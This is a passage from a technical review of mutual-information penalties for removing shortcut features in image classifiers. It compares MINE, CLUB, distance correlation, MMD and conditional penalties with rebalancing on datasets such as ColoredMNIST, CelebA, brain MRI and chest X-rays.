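4. Keep T fixed and update the encoder and both classifiers to lower the whole loss.

A small batch biases the gradient in step 3 because the logarithm of a batch average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average over past batches.

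### Lowering the estimate without removing information

A lower bound is useful for maximising mutual information because the true value must be at least as high as the bound. A penalty is meant to reduce mutual information, but the true value can be far above a low lower bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, consider lower bounds unsuitable for minimisation for this reason.

In the ColoredMNIST example, suppose that step 4 makes the encoder swap the numbers it uses for red and green. The code holds the same information as before, so the mutual information is still 0.12 bits. But T now gives its high score to the 30% of real pairs in which colour and digit class disagree. Mutual information can't be negative, but with T fixed the estimate falls from 0.12 to −0.37 bits, which lowers the encoder's loss without removing any information.

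Further updates to T would correct the estimate, so its reliability depends partly on how well T tracks changes in the encoder. Zhu and colleagues use ten inner steps per round. Ragonesi and colleagues recommend training T to convergence every time. They see this as an advantage over adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the shortcut from the code and the encoder learns to make it fail. They argue that if the second network becomes too good, its gradients become too small to train the encoder.

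The difference is smaller than they suggest. Their loss is still a minimum over the encoder of a maximum over T, and each encoder step can still exploit a fixed T, as in the colour swap. Training to convergence shortens the lag but doesn't help if T is too small or too poorly trained to detect the dependence.

Ragonesi and colleagues also use the estimated mutual information to choose a model, picking the settings that fit the training labels well and give the lowest estimate. This avoids the need for a validation set free of the shortcut, although computing the estimate does require shortcut labels. However, a run in which T failed would also have a low estimate.

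*Scalable Infomin Learning* (2023) reports that removing information doesn't require an accurate estimate of mutual information. It is enough to test for independence in "sliced" spaces, which are low-dimensional projections of the variables. An analytical approximation to this test replaces the second, adversarial network.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

Better training can't remove every source of error, because a finite sample may miss rare events. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit for any method that uses N samples to compute a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, the method will return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. For the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, the limit is about 22 nats, or 32 bits.

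That is far more than the 1 bit a two-valued shortcut can hold, but z₁ and z₂ are vectors computed from the same photograph and may share much more than the shortcut. McAllester and Stratos conclude that no meaningful guarantee is possible when the true mutual information is, say, hundreds of bits.

The difficulty with MINE is the average of exp T over mismatched pairs, which a few very high scores can dominate even if the pairs that receive them are extremely rare. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of not appearing among N samples, so a cautious bound has to allow for rare pairs that were not sampled. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues about the number of samples MINE needs. In the corrected theorem, this number grows exponentially with the range of scores T can produce.

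Showing that a split is clean requires an upper bound on the mutual information, and rare events make upper bounds even harder to establish than lower bounds. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent except that, in one image out of every N, both contain the same real number to unlimited precision. Their mutual information is then infinite, yet at least a quarter of all samples of size N contain no such image. No method can therefore guarantee a finite upper bound for every distribution of continuous codes, by the same reasoning that McAllester and Stratos use for lower bounds.

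The problem is much milder for I(z₂;s), the information that the task part carries about a two-valued shortcut, because an event that occurs once in several thousand images can add only a tiny fraction of a bit. I(z₂;s) is therefore easier to check than I(z₁;z₂), but checking it requires shortcut labels.

### CLUB and distance correlation

Cheng and colleagues designed CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, for minimisation. If p(z₁|z₂) is the probability of a shortcut part given the task part, the bound is

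CLUB(z₁;z₂) = E_real[ln p(z₁|z₂)] − E_mismatched[ln p(z₁|z₂)]

Cheng and colleagues prove that this bound is never smaller than the mutual information and that the two are equal only when z₁ and z₂ are independent. The bound can be loose. For colour and digit class it gives 0.24 bits, twice the true value. For two balanced binary attributes that agree in 95% of cases it gives 1.9 bits, although neither attribute holds more than 1 bit and the true value is 0.71. The looseness matters little if the aim is only to reduce the mutual information to zero.

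A more serious problem is that nobody knows p(z₁|z₂) for a learned code, so a second network q has to approximate it. CLUB then remains an upper bound if q is closer to the distribution of real pairs than to that of mismatched pairs. Otherwise, the error is still small if q approximates p(z₁|z₂) well. A q that ignores z₂ meets neither condition and makes the CLUB estimate zero for any two codes, even identical ones.

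CLUB also needs q to stay accurate as the encoder changes. If the encoder swaps the numbers for red and green while q stays fixed, the supposed upper bound falls from 0.24 to −0.24 bits. Unlike MINE, CLUB trains q by ordinary maximum likelihood on real pairs, so q's training does not directly oppose the encoder's, but q must still adapt to a code that changes at every step.

Distance correlation has no second network and so can't lag behind the encoder. For each batch, it measures the distance between the z₁ vectors of every two images and puts the results in a table, then does the same for z₂. After centring both tables so that every row and column averages zero, it multiplies them entry by entry and averages the products. The square root of this average is the distance covariance, dCov, and

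dCor(z₁,z₂) = dCov(z₁,z₂) / √(dCov(z₁,z₁) dCov(z₂,z₂))

The result is high when images that are close together in one part also tend to be close together in the other. Over the whole distribution, it is zero only if the parts are independent, so it also detects non-linear relations. It isn't measured in bits, and a batch gives only an estimate.

Distance correlation also depends on scale. Multiplying one unit of the code by 0.01 leaves mutual information unchanged, because the change is reversible, but the unit then has almost no effect on the distances. A task part could keep the colour in one unit with very small values, alongside several units with large values, and still have a low distance correlation with the shortcut part. Pal and colleagues suspect that the shortcut survives in Chroma-VAE's task part in this way.

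Müller and Berens also test *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two distributions through the similarities between their samples. They apply it to the distributions of z₁ and z₂, so it is close to zero when the two parts are exact copies of each other. To measure dependence, MMD would have to compare real pairs of z₁ and z₂ with mismatched pairs. Any separation between the parts under their loss would therefore have to come from something other than a penalty on dependence.

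### Recent tests of the estimators

In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested MINE and several other estimators on data whose true mutual information they knew. In one test they paired images that had nothing in common except their class. If there are ten equally common classes and both images always come from the same one, their mutual information is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

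MINE's error depended heavily on how the images were represented. On the raw pixels of MNIST digits, it was off by 0.40 nats when the true value was 2.3. On photographs that another network had compressed to 16 numbers each, its error was at most 0.02 nats, and with 512 numbers at most 0.05. This is encouraging for penalties on latent codes, which are already compressed. MINE did badly when the mutual information was high. In a test that linked the brightness of two MNIST images, its error reached 2.3 nats for a true value of 5.

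A successful penalty brings the mutual information close to zero. When the true value was zero, MINE's error rounded to 0.00 nats in every one of these image tests, but so did the error of WKL, a nearest-neighbour estimator, on the 16-number codes. When the true values were 0.50, 1.00, 1.50, 2.00 and 2.30 nats, WKL's errors were the same as those values, so it had evidently returned zero every time. An estimate of zero is therefore little evidence that the mutual information is low unless the same estimator can detect a known dependence in similar codes.

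Foresti and colleagues found no estimator that was best everywhere. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that neural estimators can be reliable when the dependence between the variables has a simple, low-dimensional form. Colour that has leaked into the task part would create such a dependence. The paper also adds consistency checks, bias corrections and confidence intervals, which a single MINE estimate lacks. However, Foresti and colleagues' benchmark used fixed data, while a penalised encoder changes its codes in whatever way lowers the estimate. An estimator could pass every test in the benchmark and still miss the colour swap if it were updated too slowly.

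### Why zero is the wrong target

Even a perfect estimator would leave the second problem. Suppose that one can read the shortcut exactly from z₁ and the core feature exactly from z₂. By the data processing inequality, reading a feature from a code can't create information, so

I(z₁;z₂) ≥ I(shortcut; core feature)

In ColoredMNIST, the mutual information between the two features is about 0.12 bits. For two balanced binary attributes that agree in 95% of cases, it is 1 − H(0.05), or about 0.71 bits. If a penalty brings I(z₁;z₂) below the mutual information between the features, at least one part must have lost some of its own feature.

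*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves this for mutual information of exactly zero. Complete labels for both attributes don't help, because the penalty conflicts with the data.

One can also work out how large the loss must be. Suppose that the shortcut loss keeps the shortcut intact in z₁ and the penalty reaches zero. Then z₂ contains no information about the shortcut, and

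I(z₂; core feature) ≤ I(z₂; core feature | shortcut) ≤ H(core feature | shortcut)

With 95% agreement, the last quantity is 0.29 bits. The task part must therefore lose at least 0.71 of the 1 bit in the core feature, which is the amount the two attributes share.

The effect on accuracy is severe. Suppose that the first class makes up 95% of the images with the shortcut and 5% of the images without it. A classifier that uses z₂ can't tell the two sets apart by the shortcut, so it must predict the first class for the same fraction p of each. It can be right on at most p + 0.05 of the images with the shortcut and (1 − p) + 0.05 of the images without it. Its average accuracy over the two sets is therefore at most 55%, however well the encoder detects the core feature. The corresponding limit for the digit class in ColoredMNIST is 80%.

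In practice, λ is finite and training settles on a compromise between accuracy and independence, so the damage may be smaller. But a stronger penalty shifts that compromise towards independence, which increases the damage.

Funke and colleagues demonstrate the conflict in a linear problem with an exact solution. The input is two numbers, each a noisy copy of one attribute. The attributes have a correlation of 0.8 in training and zero in testing. They compare ordinary regression with solutions in which the two parts have zero mutual information or zero conditional mutual information.

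| Objective | Variance explained in training | Variance explained in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Zero mutual information | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Zero conditional mutual information | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Ordinary regression compensates for the noise by using both inputs. It estimates each attribute as 0.81 times its own input plus 0.14 times the other, which helps only while the correlation lasts. When the mutual information between the outputs must be zero, the weights become 1.07 and −0.46. The model subtracts much of the other input to make its outputs uncorrelated, and it does worse than ordinary regression even on data like its training data. With the conditional constraint, the estimate of each attribute depends only on its own input.

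### Shuffling within an attribute

The conditional constraint that Funke and colleagues use is

I(z₁;z₂ | shortcut) = 0 and I(z₁;z₂ | core feature) = 0

Among images with the same value of the shortcut, the shortcut part z₁ should share no information with the task part, and the same should hold among images with the same core feature. A perfect split always satisfies this constraint. If z₁ holds exactly the shortcut, it is constant among images with the same shortcut, so it shares no information with the task part. The constraint therefore removes extra dependence between the parts without penalising the correlation between the shortcut and the core feature.

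For images, Funke and colleagues change how they make mismatched pairs. They select the images in a batch that have the same value of one attribute and shuffle the parts among those images only. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the shuffled codes from the originals, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. They repeat this for every value of every attribute, so the computation grows with the number of values. The method can't handle continuous attributes such as age unless someone divides them into categories.

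The discriminator's loss corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than the related KL divergence that defines mutual information, so the method never estimates mutual information in bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and mutual information are both zero exactly when the two parts are independent. But because training alternates between the encoder and the discriminator, the discriminator can be out of date after the encoder changes, just as T can in MINE.

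Funke and colleagues also avoided variational autoencoders because the ELBO encourages all units of the code to be independent. Chroma-VAE relies on this unconditional penalty, which would work against a conditional one.

Their first image test joins two partly hidden handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, that usually match in training. When one digit is hard to see, a network can do better by guessing from the other. Ordinary training and the unconditional penalty failed when the correlation changed, while the conditional penalty gave more consistent accuracy. Ordinary training already did well when little of the digits was hidden, so the conditional penalty's benefit depends on the core feature being noisy.

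The second test used CelebA photographs with "male" and "smiling" as the attributes. Funke and colleagues selected the images so that the two attributes had a correlation of 0.8, with most men smiling and most women not. All three methods were trained with labels for both attributes. The table shows how often each method made mistakes on validation images with the same correlation.

| Combination | Labels alone | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
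|---|---|---|---|
| Women not smiling (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Men smiling (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Women smiling (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Men not smiling (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The unconditional penalty mostly moved errors from the rare combinations to the common ones. If all four combinations count equally, the average error is 22.8% with labels alone, 22.3% with the unconditional penalty and 15.5% with the conditional one. The added errors on the common combinations and the 55% limit have the same cause: predictions that are independent of a correlated attribute must be wrong on many ordinary examples.

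The conditional penalty also left less dependence between the parts. In a version with one number per part, Funke and colleagues measured a mutual-information score on test images with uncorrelated attributes. The score averaged 0.302 with labels alone, 0.111 with the unconditional penalty and 0.042 with the conditional penalty. These images are a fairer test of separation than the training data, where even perfect codes have to share information.

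They also reduced the number of labels for each attribute from 10,260 to as few as 513, and the conditional penalty still did best when the correlation changed. The penalty can use an image that has only one of its two labels, because shuffling within "smiling" doesn't require the "male" label. This reduces the labelling needed, but someone still has to identify the shortcut and label several hundred images for it.

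### One estimate instead of two

Seo, Lee and Han (2022) use a causal argument to derive a conditional penalty in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*. A code z may be associated with the shortcut s because the encoder picked up the shortcut from the image, or because the code predicts the class y, which is correlated with the shortcut. Only the first is a fault, and conditioning on the class removes the second, so they penalise I(z;s|y). They apply this penalty to the whole code, which has no separate shortcut part.

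The obvious way to compute this quantity is to estimate I(z;s,y) and I(z;y) with two networks and subtract. Seo and colleagues expected the difference between two changing estimates to make training unstable. They avoid it with an identity:

I(z,y;s) = I(z;s|y) + I(y;s)

The left-hand side is the information that the code and the class label together give about the shortcut. The right-hand side splits this into what the code adds once the label is known and what the label gives by itself. The encoder cannot affect I(y;s), which depends only on the dataset, so minimising I(z,y;s) is the same as minimising the conditional mutual information. A single MINE network can estimate I(z,y;s). It takes the code, the class label and the shortcut label as input, and shuffling the shortcut labels across the whole batch provides the mismatched examples.

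The minimum of this estimate is I(y;s), not zero. If s is the colour in ColoredMNIST, a perfectly clean code would still give 0.53 bits. The identity also doesn't fix the weaknesses of MINE, since the encoder still minimises a lower bound.

Seo and colleagues tested the penalty on CelebA, where hair colour was the class, gender was the shortcut, and the training data had labels for both. The penalty reduced their estimate of I(z;s|y) from 0.435 for ERM to 0.111 and raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 67.4%. Average accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.5%. When they added the penalty to Group DRO, which also uses group labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.6% to 85.4%.

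But less information about the shortcut did not always mean better accuracy. Group DRO alone left 0.409 in the code, nearly as much as ERM, but had a higher worst-group accuracy than ERM with the penalty. Seo and colleagues also raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 19 points by retraining only its last layer on resampled data, which left the code unchanged. The penalty measures whether the shortcut is available in the code, but a classifier can give an available shortcut little weight and so have higher worst-group accuracy.

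Rebalancing the data can also resolve the conflict, though it too needs group labels. If one samples the rare groups more often until the class and the shortcut are independent, perfect codes share no information, and even an unconditional penalty can reach zero without damaging them. This may partly explain why Müller and Berens got their best results by combining rebalancing with methods that separate features.

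### What class labels can and cannot provide

Penalising I(z₁;z₂|y), the information the two parts share given the class, requires no group labels. One can shuffle the parts among images of the same class, using the class labels that every classification training set has. In ColoredMNIST this works perfectly, because colour and digit class share no information once the label is known.

In real data, core features and background may be correlated even within a class. Among waterbirds, for example, gulls may appear mostly over the sea and ducks mostly on ponds. The data processing inequality would then apply again, so a zero conditional penalty would require the encoder to discard some information about either the species or the scene. This may do no harm if the discarded details don't help to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but the class labels can't guarantee that.

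Rare groups also make a conditional penalty hard to estimate. In Waterbirds, a random batch of 256 training images (the size Seo and colleagues used) contains only about three waterbirds on land. A measure such as distance correlation is recalculated for every batch, so its estimate of whether background and bird vary independently among waterbirds would depend on those three images. A network such as T can learn from many batches, but the encoder changes in the meantime.

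The penalty's main limitation is that it doesn't determine which feature belongs in which part, because exchanging the contents of z₁ and z₂ leaves their mutual information unchanged. This is a problem in ColoredMNIST when the general loss has a class-conditional penalty but no shortcut loss. The intended split, with the digit in the task part, has a task loss of at least 0.81 bits. The task loss can fall to 0.47 bits if the parts are exchanged, so that the task part holds the colour, and to 0.40 bits if the task part holds both features and the shortcut part is empty. The penalty is zero in all three cases, so training would favour the last one, which doesn't separate the features.

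Something else must therefore determine what the shortcut part encodes. Müller and Berens use a label for the shortcut, as do Funke and colleagues. Chroma-VAE relies instead on the limited capacity of its shortcut part.

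## Results when the confounder is labelled

The best-tested penalties on mutual information all need a label for the confounder, such as the patient's sex, on every training image. Their results show what a penalty can do about a known shortcut, but they are not evidence that it could find an unknown one. The same labels also make it possible to rebalance the training data by sampling rare groups more often, which is much simpler. Early studies mostly compared their penalties with ordinary training and with other penalties. Later comparisons with rebalancing are more informative because both methods use the same labels.

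### From coloured digits to brain scans

Ragonesi and colleagues tested their penalty on a version of coloured MNIST with ten classes. In training, each digit has its own average colour and individual images vary around it, while test digits have random colours. The less the colours vary in training, the more reliably colour predicts the digit. With the least variation, ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy on the test digits and the penalty raised this to 86.4%. With the most variation, the figures were 87.0% and 98.2%.

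A larger penalty weight λ reduced the estimated mutual information and improved test accuracy, but it also made training less stable. Mutual information between continuous codes has no upper limit, so the penalty's gradient can overwhelm the gradient of the task loss. Ragonesi and colleagues cap the gradient to prevent this. They also found that MINE trains more steadily when the code is short.

On the digits with the least colour variation, the cross-sample method of Zhu and colleagues reached 94.3%. A version that split the code but used a more standard estimator scored 89.6%. Switching to the cross-sample estimator, which compares colour features across images, raised this to 93.3%. Also comparing which images lie close together in each part of the code added the last percentage point. The encoder learns only from the task loss and the penalty, not from the loss for predicting the shortcut,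 so training does not reward it for keeping the shortcut anywhere in the code.

Faces were harder. Both groups trained networks to recognise gender from photographs that showed only women under 30 and men over 40, then tested them on young men and older women. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy was 59.9% for an ordinary network, 68.4% for one trained with the earlier penalty and 70.4% for one trained with the cross-sample method. Ragonesi and colleagues suggest that age and gender can't be separated as cleanly as colour and shape.

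In 2023, Fay, Yang and colleagues applied a penalty of this kind to brain scans in *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based MR image processing*. Their model, MIMM, has an encoder with four convolutional and four fully connected layers, and it splits the resulting code into equal halves, one for the task and one for the confounder. They update the MINE network twice for each encoder update.

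The data were 8,326 brain scans from two large health studies, the UK Biobank and the German National Cohort (NAKO). In one test, the model classified sex, and the confounder was the study each scan came from. In the training data, 90% of the women came from the UK Biobank and 90% of the men from NAKO. When the proportions were reversed, accuracy fell by 15 points without the penalty and by less than 0.1 points with it. A classifier predicting one feature from the other feature's half was right about 63% of the time without the penalty and 54% with it, where chance is 50%.

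### Several confounders at once

MIMM can handle only one confounder. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends it to several by dividing the code into one block for the task and one for each confounder. A single MINE network estimates the mutual information between the task block and all the confounder blocks together, which keeps the extra computation small.

The joint estimate can also, in principle, detect dependence that separate estimates would miss. Suppose sex and study are independent, and the task part records only whether someone is either a woman from the British study or a man from the German one. The task part then shares no information with sex alone or with study alone, but a full bit with the pair.

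MIMM-X has two further modules that balance the losses. *Dynamic loss scaling* gives more weight to classification tasks with above-average losses and increasingly emphasizes the main task during training. The *confounder attention weighter* learns how strongly to weight each confounder block before it is passed to a classifier.

The brain-scan task was to tell people under 51 from people over 57. Sex and study each matched the age group in 90% of the 2,896 training images. The table shows accuracy on data with the same correlations, with inverted correlations and with none.

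| Method | Same correlations | Inverted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Distance correlation | 96.2% | 41.7% | 73.4% |
| MIMM, one confounder at a time | 74.4% | 45.7% | 58.9% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| MIMM-X, loss scaling only | 85.6% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
| MIMM-X, attention weighter only | 94.2% | 33.2% | 69.0% |
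| MIMM-X, neither module | 46.3% | 54.0% | 53.5% |

All of these networks used the confounder labels, even the one without a penalty, which had blocks that learned to predict sex and study. The older MIMM did poorly, probably because removing one shortcut left the other available.

Fay and colleagues emphasise that MIMM-X had the highest accuracy on the inverted set and lost only 1.4 points between the first two columns. However, its lead over rebalancing on the inverted set was 0.9 points, or about five of the 538 images. On the 1,760 balanced images, rebalancing was ahead by 4.7 points. The small loss between columns also partly reflects the lower accuracy of MIMM-X on familiar data, since a network that guessed at random would have the same accuracy in both columns.

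MIMM-X did not have less leakage than rebalancing here either. On balanced data and without a penalty, a classifier given the task part identified sex and study about 70% of the time. With either rebalancing or MIMM-X, its accuracy was within about 2.5 percentage points of chance.

Fay and colleagues ran two more tests on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pleural effusion (excess fluid around the lungs). In one test, sex and age group were both strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Accuracy on the inverted set was 42.6% without a penalty, 70.3% with rebalancing and 70.4% with MIMM-X. Rebalancing and MIMM-X also had about the same accuracy on balanced data. This time MIMM-X was less stable than rebalancing, with accuracy falling by 16 points from the correlated data to the inverted data, compared with 7 points for rebalancing.

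In the other test, Fay and colleagues manipulated only the correlation with sex. They also labelled age and the presence of other lung diseases but did not change their distributions. On the inverted set, rebalancing scored 69.4% and MIMM-X 70.2%, compared with 57.4% without a penalty. The sex block of MIMM-X still predicted effusion correctly 64.7% of the time, so some task information had leaked into it. This doesn't necessarily harm the diagnosis, which uses only the task block.

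### When the penalty empties one of the parts

Without its two balancing modules, MIMM-X performed close to chance on all three brain-scan sets. Fay and colleagues say that loss scaling prevents the easier confounder tasks from dominating the main task. Alternatively, the penalty may have been too strong for the unscaled task loss, but they report no test in which they varied λ without the modules.

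Some evidence supports the explanation that the penalty may have dominated the task loss. When age group and sex agree in 90% of cases, a task part that shares no information with sex can give at most 60% accuracy on data with that correlation, by the same argument that gives 55% for 95% agreement. The failed version scored 46.3%, which is consistent with independence being almost completely enforced. The study could still be identified from its confounder blocks at least 95.8% of the time, so it was the task part that had lost its information. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) found directly that accuracy drops when the weight on an information penalty becomes too large, and they suggested the same explanation.

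A strong penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the version with only the attention weighter failed in the opposite way. Its task part behaved much like that of the network without a penalty, with 33.2% accuracy on the inverted set, while its confounder blocks lost most of their information. On balanced data, those blocks identified sex 66.5% of the time and the study 57.3% of the time. Removing information from either side reduces the information they share, so the balance between the classification losses probably determined which side lost more.

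The full MIMM-X scored 84.2% on correlated data, well above the 60% limit. Its task part must therefore still have shared information with sex on that data, even though leakage was close to zero on balanced data, where age and sex are unrelated. The penalty is meant to remove this shared information, and MIMM-X worked because training did not fully remove it.

### Ten methods on three datasets

Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with several penalties on three datasets, each with one labelled confounder.

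- Morpho-MNIST contains handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the confounder is whether the strokes are thin or thick.
- In the CheXpert X-rays, the task is again pleural effusion and the confounder is sex.
- The OCT set contains cross-sectional scans of the retina. The task is to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the confounder is an artificial filter that removes a narrow band of spatial frequencies.

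In every training set, the class and the confounder matched in 95% of images, and the two values of each label were about equally common. The encoder reduced each image to four numbers, two for the task part and two for the shortcut part, and each pair went into a linear classifier. Müller and Berens used five-fold cross-validation, training each method five times with a different fifth of the data held out each time. They kept the version with the lowest loss on the held-out images, so they didn't use the balanced or inverted test sets to choose a model.

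Müller and Berens's ERM baseline learns both labels but has no penalty. The adversarial method is designed to remove the confounder from the whole code and has no separate shortcut part. The other penalties are MINE, distance correlation and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They also combined each method with rebalancing.

The table reports performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 50%. Each entry gives the average and standard deviation over the five runs on the inverted test sets.

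| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 |
| Adversarial | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96 ± 1 | 72 ± 9 | 92 ± 4 |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 |
| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 |
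| MINE + rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 84 ± 3 | 97 ± 2 |
| MMD | 91 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 82 ± 3 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 77 ± 3 | 93 ± 4 |

The methods differ most clearly on the chest X-rays. ERM scored 79 on balanced X-rays but 46 on inverted ones, slightly worse than chance. Distance correlation alone raised the inverted score only to 49, but combined with rebalancing it reached 85. One would expect this if the unconditional penalty conflicts with the correlation between sex and diagnosis, which rebalancing removes.

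By the same reasoning, MINE should have failed without rebalancing, but it also reached 85. Its task part can't have been fully independent of sex on data like the training set, because predictions from it would then have been right at most 55% of the time there. On balanced X-rays, a simple classifier using the task part was right 80% of the time, and the AUROC changed little between test sets. Either the penalty's weight was low enough to leave the necessary overlap, or MINE underestimated that overlap, and the published results don't show which.

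### What remained in each part

Müller and Berens also measured how well one can read each label from each part. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 30 on the balanced test sets, which shows only what that kind of classifier can find. This gives four accuracies for each split code. For ERM on the X-rays, they were:

| | Task part | Shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 68% | 63% |
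| Sex | 85% | 89% |

The task part of the code, which was meant for the diagnosis, predicted the patient's sex more reliably than it predicted the diagnosis. In a clean split, predicting effusion from the shortcut part and sex from the task part would both score 50%. The next table gives both kinds of leakage for all the methods, first for the confounder predicted from the task part, then for the task label predicted from the shortcut part. The adversarial method has only one figure because it has no shortcut part.

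| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80% / 52% | 85% / 63% | 84% / 61% |
| Rebalancing | 84% / 50% | 67% / 57% | 80% / 54% |
| Adversarial | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 64% / 52% | 76% / 56% | 77% / 52% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% / 50% | 54% / 54% | 55% / 51% |
| MINE | 48% / 50% | 52% / 50% | 53% / 50% |
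| MINE + rebalancing | 52% / 50% | 50% / 51% | 54% / 51% |
| MMD | 72% / 54% | 82% / 61% | 88% / 76% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 98% / 58% | 60% / 60% | 96% / 80% |

Rebalancing alone left much of the confounder in the task part, even where its AUROC matched that of the best penalties. On the digits, it left slightly more than ERM did. Rebalancing removes the training benefit of predicting from stroke thickness, but it does not stop the encoder from storing it. MINE and distance correlation combined with rebalancing each removed nearly all of the leakage that the test could detect. With both methods, the confounder could still be read from the shortcut part at least 86% of the time.

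The low leakage that Fay and colleagues found with rebalancing is harder to reconcile with these figures. In their two X-ray tests, as in their brain scans, the task part revealed sex no more than about 55% of the time. Neither study isolates the cause of the discrepancy, but the two groups used different networks and training settings, and Fay and colleagues kept their balancing modules on for rebalancing in the brain-scan test.

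### Why maximum mean discrepancy may fail

MMD was the only penalty that made leakage worse than ERM in both directions on any dataset. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel-based measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed, and they call for further study. A more basic reason may be that their formula compares the distributions of the two parts instead of measuring dependence, though this is an inference that they did not test. For a batch of N images, the penalty is

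average similarity within the task part + average similarity within the shortcut part − 2 × average similarity between the parts

Suppose each part records one fair coin toss as 0 or 1. Apart from sampling error, the penalty is zero whether the parts record the same toss or two unrelated tosses. If one part instead records its toss as 0 or 5, the penalty is positive even when the tosses are unrelated.

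The formula barely depends on which two parts came from the same image. Only N of the N² comparisons between parts involve such pairs, or 2% for the batches of 50 that Müller and Berens used on the X-rays and less for the other datasets. These comparisons also push slightly in the wrong direction, because the penalty falls when the two parts of an image are alike.

An encoder can therefore lower the penalty by storing the same mixture of features in both parts. This is roughly what happened on the retinal scans with MMD and rebalancing, where the task part revealed the filter 96% of the time and the shortcut part revealed drusen 80% of the time. The X-ray results match this explanation less well, because combining MMD with rebalancing reduced leakage from the task part to 60%.

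### Correlation strength and training time

The benefit of all these methods depends on how strong the correlation is. Müller and Berens repeated the training with weaker and stronger correlations, always testing on the inverted sets. On the digits, no method was much better than ERM when the confounder and the class agreed in up to 85% of cases. At 95%, most methods improved AUROC by about 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best ones improved it by 25 to 30. On the retinal scans, the improvement began at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%, so there is no general threshold below which one can ignore a confounder.

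Correlations above 90% also occur outside experiments. Müller and Berens cite a widely used collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which almost all the positive images came from a single source.

The penalties differed even more in training time than in AUROC. These are the minutes each method needed to converge on one graphics card:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
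| ERM | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| MINE | 501 | 52 | 76 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 103 | 23 | 63 |

MINE, with its many estimator updates, took more than eight hours on the digits, while distance correlation with rebalancing achieved a similar result in three minutes.

Fay and colleagues defend MIMM-X partly on the grounds that rebalancing enlarged their brain-scan training set by 224%. But a larger training set doesn't always mean longer training. In the benchmark, rebalancing needed fewer passes through the data than ERM, and training took about the same time or less.

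### What the penalty adds to rebalancing

The penalty usually improves accuracy little over rebalancing. On the inverted digits and X-rays, the best penalties beat rebalancing by one point of AUROC. On the retinal scans they beat it by eight points, but the rebalancing results varied by nine points between runs, so the penalty may mainly have prevented some poor runs. MIMM-X beat rebalancing by less than one point on each of its inverted test sets.

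De Moura Matos and colleagues separately measured the effects of an information penalty and of giving more weight to the rare groups, which has much the same effect as rebalancing. Their method removes neurons from a trained network, using confounder labels to decide which ones. They tested it on digits whose background colour matched the class in 99% of training images. With neither correction, the reduced network scored 91.9% on test images without the correlation. Weighting alone raised this to 96.0%, the penalty alone gave 91.1%, and both together gave 96.1%.

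The penalty makes more difference to leakage, at least in the benchmark. Adding distance correlation to rebalancing made the confounder harder to predict from the task part, with accuracy falling from 84% to 52% on the digits, from 67% to 54% on the X-rays and from 80% to 55% on the retinal scans. Someone who only needs the original classifier may gain nothing from this, since MMD with rebalancing scored 97 on the inverted digits even though stroke thickness could be predicted almost perfectly from the task part. Leakage matters more if someone later trains a new classifier on the task part with correlated data, because that classifier could use the confounder again.

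A penalty can also work where rebalancing is impossible. Ragonesi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues trained on face photographs that included no young men and no older women, so there were no rare examples to show more often. Their penalties still improved accuracy on those groups by roughly 9 and 11 points. But age completely determined gender in the training photographs, so a code with no information about age could not have predicted gender there at all. These improvements must also have come from a penalty that training only partly satisfied.

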